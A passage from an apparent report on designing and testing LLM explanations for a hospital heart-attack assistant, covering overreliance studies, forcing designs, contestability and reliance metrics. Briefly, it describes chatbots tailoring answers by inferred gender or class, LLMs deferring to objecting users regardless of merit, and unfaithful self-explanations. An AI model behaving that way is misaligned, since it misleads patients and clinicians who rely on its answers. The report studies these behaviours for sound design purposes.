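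Chen and colleagues then built a dashboard that shows the model's guesses about the user beside the chat, each with a confidence percentage. Users can correct a guess and have the model answer again. Nineteen people tried it while asking for an outfit, a travel plan and an exercise plan. After six turns, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over the whole conversation, they were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). The size of that gap is uncertain because the study included only eight men and 11 women, most of them students or researchers.

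The dashboard helped people notice unequal treatment. One man found out why the chatbot kept suggesting dresses. When he set his social class to low, the chatbot cut the ten-day trip he had asked for to eight days. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. People strongly wanted to see the profile (6.1 out of 7), although five found it uncomfortable and seven worried about privacy. Correcting the profile can also be unpleasant. One participant pointed out that a poor person may not enjoy having to select "low".

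Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to how accurately it had inferred who they were. Chen and colleagues describe this as calibrating trust, but a chatbot can infer a user's age correctly and still recommend the wrong dose. A hospital that displays an accurate profile of the user may gain trust for a reason largely unrelated to the quality of its diagnoses.

Some later systems use profiles of what people prefer, which are less intrusive than guesses about who they are. *User-Centric Design Paradigms for Trust and Control in Human-LLM-Interactions* (Belosevic, 2025), a survey of 60 papers from 2022 to 2025, includes one such system that lets users edit their profile. Only four of the 60 papers mainly concern tools for protecting privacy.

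The hospital does not need to infer anyone's social class to explain a blood test. If it infers a reader's role or vocabulary, it can show what it inferred in one line, such as "Written for a patient, in everyday words", with a button to change it.

### Letting readers choose the level

Letting readers set the level of detail removes most of the need to guess about them. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) had 16 people, mostly academics in science and technology, use both an ordinary chat and one with a five-step slider for the complexity of each answer. Thirteen valued the slider's flexibility, and seven typed the level they wanted into their follow-up questions. But ten thought the levels should differ more, and six could hardly tell some neighbouring levels apart.

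The researchers then tested whether models can write explanations at five distinct levels. Each model answered 98 scientific questions for five audiences, from a college student to a senior researcher. The researchers measured each answer's jargon (the share of words outside a list of 3,000 familiar ones), number of separate facts, and length. A set of five answers passed on a measure only if that measure rose from each audience to the next. The table gives the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning, which did best on jargon.

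| Audiences | Jargon rose at every step | Facts rose at every step | Length rose at every step | All three did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College student to senior researcher | 46% | 33% | 87% | 17% |
| Child to expert | 80% | 41% | 94% | 32% |

Five different texts in random order would pass less than 1% of the time, so Panigrahi and August are too harsh in calling another model's score of 51% for facts close to chance. The models responded to the requested level, but not reliably. Newer models may do better.

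The results for facts matter most in a hospital. At the last step, from postdoctoral researcher to senior researcher, the number of facts did not rise in almost a quarter of cases. Someone who asks for more detail could therefore lose a fact that the simpler version contained. Checking the length wouldn't catch this, because a text can get longer while explaining fewer things. It would be safer to offer two or three clearly different levels, and to build each one by adding to the level below instead of asking the LLM to rewrite everything.

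In *From Prompting to Partnering* (Thu and Kocaballi, 2025), eight regular ChatGPT users reported that the chatbot sometimes assumed knowledge they didn't have and sometimes explained things they already knew. Most liked the idea of a profile where they could enter their profession, skills or goals. Six of the eight then tried a mock-up with five new features, including a panel for changing the length, tone and "temperature" of a response.

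Temperature sets how randomly the model chooses words, so changing it can change the answer. A patient who moves that control might get a different diagnosis without realizing it. The mock-up also underlined less certain passages in yellow, and one participant said this increased their trust. The underlining could not reflect any real measure of reliability, because the interface was simulated.

Belosevic sorts the 60 papers into seven approaches to user control: checking accuracy in the interface, fitting the LLM into expert work, explaining outputs, involving users in design and learning, writing together with the LLM, using style to calibrate trust, and protecting personal data. Most of the tools for expert work treat their users as equally skilled. Users who can customize a system can usually change surface features such as its tone, but they get little help in questioning its assumptions.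 Judged by how well it helps her question the system, a button that lets the patient report an error in her record gives her more power than a slider does.

### What may change and what has to stay the same

The Hawaii flights show what can go wrong when a model adapts more than the wording. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier research suggesting that models may give worse answers to people who seem less educated. Designers can guard against this by splitting the explanation into two parts.

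| May change with the reader | Must stay the same for everyone |
|---|---|
| The order of supporting details | The suggestion itself |
| Vocabulary and units | How often it is right in cases like this |
| Depth, beyond the first layer | The strongest fact against it, and its main limits |
| Examples and comparisons | What would settle the question, and when |

The tone can be warmer for the patient than for the doctor, as long as it doesn't make the suggestion sound more or less certain. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), the style of explanation significantly changed how often people followed an AI's predictions (p = 0.03), but their accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.44). If the patient's text is gentle and the doctor's is assertive, the two may follow the same suggestion at different rates for no medical reason.

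Two accurate texts can lead people to disagree. The patient's current text warns that the program "is often wrong about people with kidney disease". Her daughter reads this, concludes that a heart attack is unlikely, and urges her to refuse the angiogram. The cardiologist has read that 22 of 40 similar patients had a heart attack, and thinks a heart attack is slightly more likely than not. The daughter and the cardiologist argue about the angiogram without noticing that they have read different descriptions of the same 40 patients.

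A shared evidence record, like the one from which XstrAI writes all its versions, makes this easier to prevent. The hospital could use it as follows:

1. The assistant makes its suggestion before it receives any information about the reader. A program then stores the suggestion, its confidence and its limits as numbered entries.
2. The designer marks the entries that every version must include.
3. The LLM writes each version, and a checker rejects any that omits a marked entry or changes its strength.
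4. When an entry changes, the system updates all versions together and logs which one each person saw.

The second step is necessary because two texts based on the same record can still include different facts. One could mention only the 22 patients who had a heart attack, and the other only the 18 who didn't. With the count as a marked entry, the patient's warning would become "In people with kidney disease, this program has been right only a little more than half the time." The patient should also be able to open the doctor's version, so that she and her daughter can compare the two.

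### How differently people respond

Adapting explanations makes sense only if people respond to them differently. In *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), 136 people identified 12 birds, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right half the time. The advice came with either a written explanation or three example photos. Half of the explanations did not match the species the AI had named.

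| Group | Explanation | Correct alone | Correct with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | Text | 6% | 46% |
| Beginners | Photos | 8% | 43% |
| Experienced birdwatchers | Text | 48% | 57% |
| Experienced birdwatchers | Photos | 46% | 55% |

The experienced group did better with the AI than either they or the AI did alone. Beginners improved far more but never beat the AI's 50% accuracy. Their accuracy also fell when the explanation didn't match the AI's answer, from 49% to 43% with text and from 49% to 37% with photos.

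Even experienced birdwatchers were more likely to give up a right answer when the AI gave a good explanation for a wrong one. When the AI contradicted them, they kept their right answer 57% of the time if the photos in its explanation didn't match the species it had named, but only 29% of the time if all three photos did.

This complicates Wang and Ding's finding, which Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite, that more capable users respond to the quality of the reasoning. The experienced birdwatchers also responded to quality, and it misled them. A better-argued explanation therefore won't protect the cardiologist from error if it supports a wrong diagnosis.

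Spitzer and colleagues also looked at cognitive style, meaning whether people prefer information in words or pictures. People with a more verbal style did better with text, and those with a less verbal style did better with photos (p = 0.044). There was a similar pattern in how well people resisted wrong advice, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.081). The text and photos also contained different information, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

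Matching the format to the person might also make faulty explanations more misleading, but the researchers found no significant evidence that cognitive style changed how much such explanations affected reliance. Verbal people who read text were correct 63.5% of the time when the text matched the AI's answer and 51.0% when it didn't. Two thirds of that gap existed before they saw any advice, when they were correct on 43.8% of the first set of birds and 35.4% of the second.

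These findings don't justify giving patients a questionnaire about their thinking style. The hospital can show the troponin results as both a sentence and a small chart, so patients can use whichever they find easier.

A system that adapts to what people click could show even less of the evidence to those who already rely most on the AI. In a fact-checking experiment with 208 people, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found that those who reported relying more on the AI tended to use its explanations, while those who reported relying less tended to use the underlying documents. The study can't show whether the reliance or the choice of material came first. But a system that learned from these habits would show more AI-written explanations, and fewer of the documents, to the people who relied on it most.

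### Whether adapting improves decisions

Few experiments have compared how adapted and uniform explanations affect both the quality of people's decisions and their satisfaction. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) reports that earlier work by Tintarev and Masthoff found personalized explanations of recommendations could make people more satisfied but their decisions less effective, possibly because such explanations focus on features the person already likes and omit reasons to choose something else. The paper also cites a study by Nimmo and colleagues that found few of the personal characteristics it examined were associated with how well people actually understood a system.

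A system that chooses explanations by users' ratings may reject one that helps them. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), 288 people judged loan applications with different kinds of help. They found counterfactuals less understandable than other explanations, but counterfactuals reduced their mental effort and increased their reliance on the AI, particularly when it was right.

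A fair test of personalization also needs a strong uniform explanation for comparison, because personalization can add little when one version is best for nearly everybody. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) set out to test explanations chosen for a person's preferences, for their performance, or for a balance of both. The baselines were randomly chosen explanations and explanations in ordinary language for everyone. An earlier phase of the research had found that the language explanations produced the best performance and suited most people's preferences.

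*Learning from How Users Interpret* uses a design that would suit a hospital. Everyone reads the same sentences, and only their order changes. The researchers compare orders based on the reader's own history, another person's history, and everybody else's history with an order chosen by an LLM. They measure comprehension with objective questions. If the order based on another person's history works as well as the one based on the reader's own, the benefit doesn't come from personalization, and the hospital can avoid storing readers' histories.

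An explanation can also adapt to how much the user trusts the system at that moment. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) hypothesizes that supporting reasons help most when trust is low, and that showing them only then leads to better decisions than always showing them. This would help with a doctor who rejects good advice out of habit. But the patient with kidney disease has good grounds for low trust, and more reasons supporting a heart attack diagnosis could persuade her to ignore those grounds.

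Until more experiments measure decisions, the hospital has reasonable grounds for adapting vocabulary, since people can't use words they don't understand, but much weaker grounds for giving each person different reasons.

### A nurse who is also the patient

Suppose the 61-year-old woman with chest pain works as a nurse on the hospital's orthopaedic ward. Lying in the emergency department, she logs in to the assistant on her phone with her staff account. The account identifies her as a nurse, so the system shows her the clinicians' version.

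Everything on the screen is accurate, but it omits what she needs as a patient: a request to stay, a list of the symptoms for which she should call someone, and a statement that she can refuse the angiogram. She also reads that a steady troponin would point towards kidney disease. At 15:10 she may see the second result before any doctor does, decide that it looks steady enough, and get dressed to leave. The screen also has a button for rejecting the suggestion, which only the clinician responsible for her care should be able to use. The log records a staff member opening a patient's file, so an auditor could later mistake her for part of the treating team.

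The other methods could fail too. If she types "Is my repeat trop back?", an LLM would probably infer from her vocabulary that she is a clinician. If the system asks her occupation, she will truthfully answer "nurse". Given a detail slider, she would probably choose the highest level, which is safe only if that level keeps the instructions for patients.

The system made its mistake by treating her job as her role. Before choosing a version, it should establish her relationship to this record. A program can compare the staff account with the patient's identity, or the screen can ask, "Is this record yours?" If she answers yes, she gets a patient's access rights and instructions, whatever her job. She can then choose clinical vocabulary, and the text might read:

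> You are reading this as a patient, in clinical terms. (Change)
>
> Dr Okafor is checking whether you are having a heart attack. We don't know yet. Your troponin was 45 ng/L at 14:10, and your ECG shows no ST elevation. Your kidney disease could also explain the troponin. The repeat test is due at 15:10. The assistant suggested a heart attack. It made the same suggestion, with the same confidence, for 40 past patients with kidney disease, and 22 of them had one. Please stay until Dr Okafor has gone through the new result with you. Call the nurse on duty straight away if your pain gets worse, or if you feel faint or short of breath. You may need an angiogram. The contrast dye can harm your kidneys, so ask about the risks of having it and of not having it. You can say no.

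When the system can't tell whether a nurse is reading as a patient or at work, the patient's version is the safer default. A nurse on duty who gets it by mistake can switch in a few seconds by pressing "Change", but a patient who gets the clinicians' version may not realize that anything is missing.

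## Keeping the user's own judgement in use

A cardiologist who gets the right version of an explanation may still not question it. In the earlier example, the family doctor phones to say that the patient's troponin was 44 in the spring, almost the same as today. The assistant doesn't have this information, so the cardiologist has to notice that it undermines the assistant's suggestion. This is harder when the screen already shows a complete argument for a heart attack.

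An explanation can weaken user agency even if every statement in it is true. It covers only the information the system had but reads as if it were complete, so a reader may check that it makes sense and never ask what it leaves out.

### How reasoning crowds out private knowledge

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) reports an experiment in which 752 people played hiring managers. Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education and experience, and participants had 10 past decisions to learn from. For each candidate, they first decided alone, then saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents each time they were right.

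For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the AI had the same information. For the next 20, participants also saw a score for personality fit, which counted more than education or experience in the formula that determined the correct answers. The AI never received this score, and the researchers told participants this. One group saw only the AI's recommendation, another saw it with one paragraph of reasoning, and a third with three paragraphs.

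| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when both had the same information | Agreed with the AI when they had the private score | Accuracy gained from the private score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief reasoning | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive reasoning | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

All three groups used the private score. But people who saw reasoning agreed with the AI significantly more often once they had the score, and gained significantly less accuracy from it (p = 0.042 for brief reasoning and 0.002 for extensive). One paragraph of reasoning had about the same effect as three, so shortening it would not have solved the problem.

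One of the study's examples suggests how this happens. A candidate scored 1 for education and 3 for experience. The AI recommended rejection because the company had rejected someone with the same experience and much better education. But the company may have rejected that earlier person for a poor personality fit, so the comparison was less decisive than it sounded. Only the participant could check this, and nothing in the AI's argument prompted them to.

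The harm was probably smaller than the last column suggests, because part of the smaller gain reflects a higher starting point. Gains are measured from the first 20 candidates, where reasoning had already made people slightly more accurate because the AI was better at the task than they were.

The reasoning was also more one-sided than a raw trace, because an LLM had rewritten Gemini's full reasoning for the study. The researchers told the LLM to give three reasons supporting the decision in the long version and to avoid phrases such as "difficult to decide" in the short one. A text that kept the model's doubts might have persuaded people less, although many commercial products also condense their traces.

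Help may do less harm if it leaves users to complete the argument themselves. In a tutoring task, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that written reasoning significantly increased people's acceptance of wrong AI suggestions (p = 0.004), while highlighting in the text did not (p = 0.48). Wrong suggestions in every form still misled people compared with having no AI.

### Arguments for and against the answer

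If an explanation argues only one side, the designer can add the other. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tried this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high-school graduates, who could follow the explanations but would struggle to solve the problems. Each person judged whether eight AI answers were correct, and four of them were wrong.

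The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. The table gives the results. "False trust" is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
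| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that two-sided explanations are the only kind that really helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. They state that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust compared with no explanation, but the group with no explanation had the highest false trust. Full traces also tied with two-sided explanations on accuracy, at 60.4% each in the paper's main table.

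False trust is misleading here. People who saw an argument for the answer accepted more wrong answers than people who saw no explanation, but their false trust was lower because they also accepted many more right answers. The share of wrong answers that people accepted is a more direct measure of overreliance, and it was lowest with two-sided explanations.

Few of the differences are statistically significant. In the paper's main statistical model, people judged answers more accurately with two-sided explanations than with none (p = 0.032), and they were more likely to accept a wrong answer with a one-sided argument than with a two-sided one (p = 0.017). Accuracy did not differ significantly between two-sided explanations and full traces (p = 0.933), and two-sided explanations did not significantly reduce the acceptance of wrong answers compared with no explanation (p = 0.156). The researchers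 made 12 comparisons of people's judgements, and neither significant result would remain significant after a strict correction for that many comparisons. They did not run significance tests on false trust, and its margins of error overlap widely.

The results also varied with how well people knew the problem. Before seeing the AI's answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. The table shows how often each group judged the AI's answer correctly.

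| What people saw with the answer | Knew the solution | Might solve it with time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Argument for the answer | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Full reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |

People who might have solved the problem did best with two-sided explanations, perhaps because they knew enough to weigh the arguments but still needed them. People who said they knew the solution did worst with two-sided explanations and best with no explanation. Those who could not solve the problem did slightly better with the full trace, which also gave them the lowest false trust (43.9%, compared with 45.9%). The paper tests none of these differences, and each figure comes from only some of the roughly 200 judgements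 in its condition, so designers should treat them as hints.

The arguments against the answers were often weak. One argument against a correct calculus answer was that it would be wrong if someone had mishandled a substitution or got a sign wrong, with no actual mistake identified. A model can write a warning like that about any answer, so it works much like a general hedge. In the heart case, the cardiologist could check "Kidney disease can also keep troponin at this level", but would learn nothing from "The diagnosis could be wrong if the assistant misread the results".

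People found the most persuasive text, the one-sided argument, helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 72% for two-sided explanations and 57% for full traces. But a different model had written the one-sided arguments after the answer existed. People accepted 87% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they didn't, yet they judged a larger share correctly when they didn't (67%, compared with 56%). A trace that made no sense to them may therefore have served as a useful warning.

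### Asking for the user's answer first

Another remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Doctors already use checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt quick judgements, measures that researchers call cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied them to AI advice. Their 199 participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations and was right 75% of the time.

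Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. The forcing designs made others answer first, wait 30 seconds, or press a button to see it. The table combines these three designs and covers only the choice of which ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
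| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance but did not remove it, since people still did much better without the AI when it was wrong. The designs made no difference to accuracy across all meals. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the study doesn't show that answering first works better than a delay or a button.

The evidence that forcing designs take more effort and are liked less is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. People rated these designs more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64) but no more difficult, and did not like them significantly less. However, people who caught more of the AI's mistakes tended to find the task harder and to like and trust the system less.

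Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who enjoy effortful thinking with people who don't. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs significantly helped only the first group with the full task, which included choosing the best replacement. Both groups improved by similar amounts at spotting the right ingredient. Designers should check whether a design helps some users more than others, but this study doesn't show that it always will.

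Having users answer first offers limited protection against a persuasive explanation. Everyone in the hiring study decided alone first, yet the AI's reasoning still led them to disregard what they knew. In the loan study by He and colleagues, people also often gave up a right answer after talking to an LLM agent. An initial answer does record what the person thought before the AI intervened, so a reviewer can later compare it with the final decision.

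What the system prompts people to think about may matter too. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several forcing designs for AI-assisted writing. A design called Assumptions had an advantage in accuracy, but the advantage was not uniform once the researchers accounted for differences between participants.

### Showing evidence in place of a verdict

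The system can also help users search for evidence without giving its own conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They asked people recruited online to check whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker had searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. The researchers showed different groups different parts of this output.

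The study focused on 280 sentences where the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only about 60% of the time. People who saw only the search results and quotations, without the fact-checker's verdict, judged 79.3% of sentences correctly when that verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than people without help (64.0% compared with 61.5%). No other version improved people's accuracy when the verdict was right without lowering it when the verdict was wrong.

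Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to between 84% and 86% when the fact-checker was right. When it was wrong, people who saw the reasoning and verdict did significantly worse than people with no help. Another group saw two opposing arguments, one for each verdict. This neither helped nor harmed, which is another reason for caution about two-sided explanations.

When Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with more practised participants, the quoted evidence no longer significantly improved accuracy, and the full output with verdict and confidence reduced it. A display that helps new doctors may therefore need to change as they gain experience.

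*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports the fact-checking experiment with 208 people described earlier. Each of the eight claims came with an AI's verdict, its certainty and two documents that opened with a click. Participants could use the AI's verdict or say that the claim needed more research. Two groups also got a written explanation.

Participants reported using the documents in 68% of decisions, more than any other source of information. Almost two thirds of them opened both documents for every claim, far more than clicked on Theta's sources in the earlier experiment. The documents were part of the page, so opening them took little effort. Participants used the AI's prediction in 73% of the cases where it was right and 36% of those where it was wrong, and the written explanations didn't significantly change these rates. However, everyone saw the prediction,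 so the experiment can't show what would happen without it.

Explanations reduced how much people read. Of the people given no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those given one. The documents didn't name their sources, so people looked for other signs of credibility, and some trusted statistics simply because they were numbers.

In the pilot sessions, the researchers first asked participants whether each claim was true, and people read the documents and largely ignored the AI. The researchers then asked whether to use the AI's prediction, which drew attention back to the AI. Only a few people took part, so this is just a hint, but a hospital could apply it by asking a cardiologist "What do you think is raising her troponin?", which directs attention to the patient, instead of "Accept this suggestion?", which directs it to the assistant.

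### When the assistant asks the questions

Asking users for information the assistant lacks can bring in their private knowledge, but it can also make them less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday tasks such as planning a trip or buying a smart lock. Half answered two questions about their preferences before receiving a recommendation, and half received one immediately. Two of each person's three recommendations broke a requirement stated in the task.

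| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Responses without an error accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Responses with an error accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Felt that the assistant understood what mattered to them (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

All these differences were significant. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the recommendations fitted people's preferences better. But acceptance rose by nearly as much for faulty responses as for sound ones. General trust in the assistant did not change significantly.

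People were more likely to miss an error in a part of the task the assistant had asked them about. They accepted 60% of responses with such an error, compared with 43% when the error was elsewhere. In the lock task, for example, the assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install the lock alone, then recommend one that suited this preference but would take two weeks to arrive, although it had to be installed within one week. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes that part of the task feel settled. The recommendation also visibly followed the person's answer, which may have had the same effect, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

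They recommend that the system do extra checks on exactly those parts and show which requirements it has checked. If the hospital's assistant asks whether the patient has taken her usual tablets, the screen should show how the answer affected the suggestion. From "Thanks, I've taken that into account", the cardiologist would learn only that the question was closed.

### Notes about influence

A preliminary proposal is to attach layered notes to a model's output explaining how the text may influence users. The notes would be informative, justificatory, causal or precautionary. The proposal draws on a view of manipulation as influence that someone chooses without regard to whether it gives people good reasons. Explanations would then have an ethical purpose as well as a technical one.

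In the heart case, an informative note might list the facts behind the suggestion, and a justificatory note might give the medical reasons for it. A causal note would explain why the text emphasizes the troponin, and a precautionary note might warn that the text presents only one side. The causal note is the hardest to write truthfully, because a model's account of its own behaviour can be plausible but unfaithful. All four would add text to a screen that already has too much. The most practical option is a short precautionary note whose wording the hospital fixes, such as "This argument does not include anything you have learned from the patient." Nobody has tested such notes on users, and the hiring study gives some reason for doubt, since participants there knew exactly what the AI lacked.

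### What it takes to contest an output

Telling users that they may disagree does little unless they can act on their disagreement. To contest an output, a person needs to see the reason given for it, have a way to add missing facts, and get a response to the objection.

The reason an explanation gives has to be specific enough for a user to see when it is wrong. "Findings consistent with a heart attack" gives a cardiologist nothing to correct, but anyone who has an earlier troponin result can correct "No earlier troponin result available". Users also have to realize that they know something the system doesn't. Chen, Gao and Liang raise this problem when they propose systems that users could interrupt to ask whether the AI had considered a particular fact. The "Missing" line in the cardiologist's first layer helps users realize this.

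Users should be able to add a fact next to the line it corrects. The system should record who added it, when, and how they know it, since a result heard over the phone is less certain than a printed one. It should also keep the original record so that an auditor can see both the original and the correction.

The response has to show what the new fact changed. The system can run the assistant again with the fact included and display both suggestions. But the suggestion may change only because the LLM tends to agree with anyone who objects. Palod and colleagues cite research in which training models to be warm made them less accurate and more likely to agree with users. The designer can check for this by adding irrelevant facts and mistaken objections to old cases. If the suggestion changes as readily for these as for a genuine earlier test result, the assistant is deferring to the user regardless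 of whether the new information matters.

A patient may have a legal right to some information about an automated decision, but an explanation alone doesn't correct her record or stop an angiogram. A person with the authority to do both has to read her objection in time and tell her what will change or why nothing will change.

### The cardiologist's screen

The hospital can combine the more promising of these measures, although nobody has tested them together. At 14:15 the screen shows the troponin result, the ECG and the patient's kidney disease, but not yet the suggestion. It also displays the question "What do you think is raising her troponin?" with three buttons: heart attack, kidney disease, and not sure yet. The cardiologist can skip the question, and it does not appear if the patient is unstable.

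The hospital should reserve this step for cases where the assistant is known to be weak, such as patients with kidney disease. A question that appears for every patient would take more time, and users would soon answer it out of habit. Jain and colleagues found that a similar division of work improved accuracy. The AI alone was 87.7% accurate. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when people judged the sentences the AI was not confident about, and to 91.3% when those people also saw the evidence.

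After the cardiologist answers, the suggestion appears with the strongest fact against it. The "Missing" line now has a button, "Add a result", and the cardiologist enters what the family doctor said. With invented test results, the screen replies:

> A troponin result of 44 ng/L from April has been added. The family doctor gave it by phone, and it has not yet been confirmed in writing. The assistant suggested a heart attack in 18 of 20 runs with this result and in 19 of 20 without it. A level that has hardly changed since April fits kidney disease, but the assistant's suggestion does not reflect this. The second troponin is due at 15:10.

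A program shows the third statement, whose wording cardiologists approved in advance, when the two values are close and the suggestion stays the same. The count of 22 in 40 past patients also disappears from the screen, because the hospital hasn't checked how often the assistant is right about people with an earlier result.

The cardiologist now has good grounds to wait for the second test before starting blood-thinning drugs. But information the assistant doesn't have can also be a reason not to wait. If the patient has turned grey and started sweating, for example, waiting may be dangerous. The button should therefore accept any new fact, including one that supports the suggestion.

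The log records the cardiologist's first answer, the added result, both sets of runs and the final decision. Six months later, the auditor can look for cases where a doctor added a correct fact but the assistant's suggestion didn't change, and cases where a doctor's first answer was right but the final decision followed the assistant.

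## Testing whether trust matches reliability

The cardiologist's screen now has a question, a warning, a count of past patients and a button for adding results. These may help cardiologists notice a wrong suggestion, or may only make them feel well informed. The hospital can find out before launch by testing the screen on old cases in which doctors later settled the diagnosis.

### Setting up the test

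*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment whose basic design a hospital could copy. In it, 200 people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each review, they gave an initial answer, saw an AI's advice and then gave a final answer. Half saw only the advice, and the others also saw which words had influenced the AI. Participants earned an extra 12 cents for each correct decision.

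The AI was right about 86% of reviews, so a random selection would have included only about two errors per person. The researchers instead chose eight reviews that the AI had judged correctly and eight that it had got wrong. A test needs plenty of errors because overreliance can only show when the output is wrong. Using the system's own errors, as they did, also helps because invented ones may be easier to spot. But people who keep meeting errors may become more suspicious than they would be at work. The hospital could add a second session with a realistic error rate.

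Comparing a user's answers before and after the advice shows what the advice changed. If a cardiologist first says "kidney disease" and then accepts the assistant's wrong diagnosis of heart attack, the assistant has caused an error. If the first answer was also "heart attack", the assistant has only failed to prevent one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 of them asked for an answer before the advice. But asking can itself make people more careful, as it did in the experiment with photos of meals, so the test may overstate how well a screen works if it normally shows its suggestion at once. This matters less for the hospital, because its screen already asks first when the patient has kidney disease.

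Some participants should see the suggestion without an explanation, so the hospital can tell what the explanation adds. Another group could get a placebo text, like the one Lukassen and colleagues gave their LLM judges. Palod and colleagues usefully had everyone judge the same four problems, which made the groups easy to compare, plus four drawn at random from a larger set, so the results did not depend on a few hand-picked problems.

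In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were laypeople or crowd workers. The hospital should test each version on the people who will read it, using decisions they actually face. Cardiologists would choose between treating and waiting. Volunteers could stand in for emergency patients, since showing real patients deliberately wrong diagnoses would be dangerous. They would read the patient version for an imaginary case and say what they would do next. Auditors could look for faults that testers planted in copies of old files. Any bonus should reflect the harm each mistake would do, so that participants have a reason to check the system's output.

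Recruiting enough people is the hardest part. Suppose cardiologists accept half of the wrong suggestions without an explanation, and the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 35% with one, at the usual 5% significance level. If decisions were independent, it would need about 167 decisions about wrong suggestions in each group. But decisions by the same person tend to be alike. If each cardiologist judges eight wrong suggestions and the correlation between their decisions is 0.2, the required number of decisions grows by a factor of 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.4. The hospital then needs about 50 people per group, compared with 21 if decisions were independent.

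Few hospitals have 100 cardiologists, so several hospitals could run the test together, or each cardiologist could use both versions of the screen, in random order, on different cases. The second option usually needs fewer people, although what they learn from one version may affect how they use the other.

### Measuring reliance

In this invented example, three groups of doctors judge the same 100 cases, choosing between heart attack and kidney disease. Half of the assistant's suggestions are wrong. One group sees only the suggestion. The second also sees a fluent argument for it. The third sees the suggestion with checks, which are the strongest fact against it and a list of missing information. The doctors' first answers are the same in every group.

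| First answer | Suggestion | Cases | Accepted, suggestion alone | Accepted with argument | Accepted with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 8 | 14 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | 12 | 18 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Three measures use only the final decisions:

overreliance rate = wrong suggestions accepted ÷ all wrong suggestions

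underreliance rate = right suggestions rejected ÷ all right suggestions

false trust = wrong suggestions accepted ÷ all suggestions accepted

False trust equals one minus precision, where precision is the share of accepted suggestions that are right. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two further measures, which count only the cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right

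relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong

| Measure | Suggestion alone | With argument | With checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | 64% | 76% | 52% |
| Underreliance | 24% | 12% | 16% |
| False trust | 46% | 46% | 38% |
| Relative AI reliance | 40% | 70% | 60% |
| Relative self-reliance | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Final decisions that were right | 56% | 56% | 66% |
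| Trust questionnaire (1 to 7) | 4.4 | 5.6 | 4.3 |

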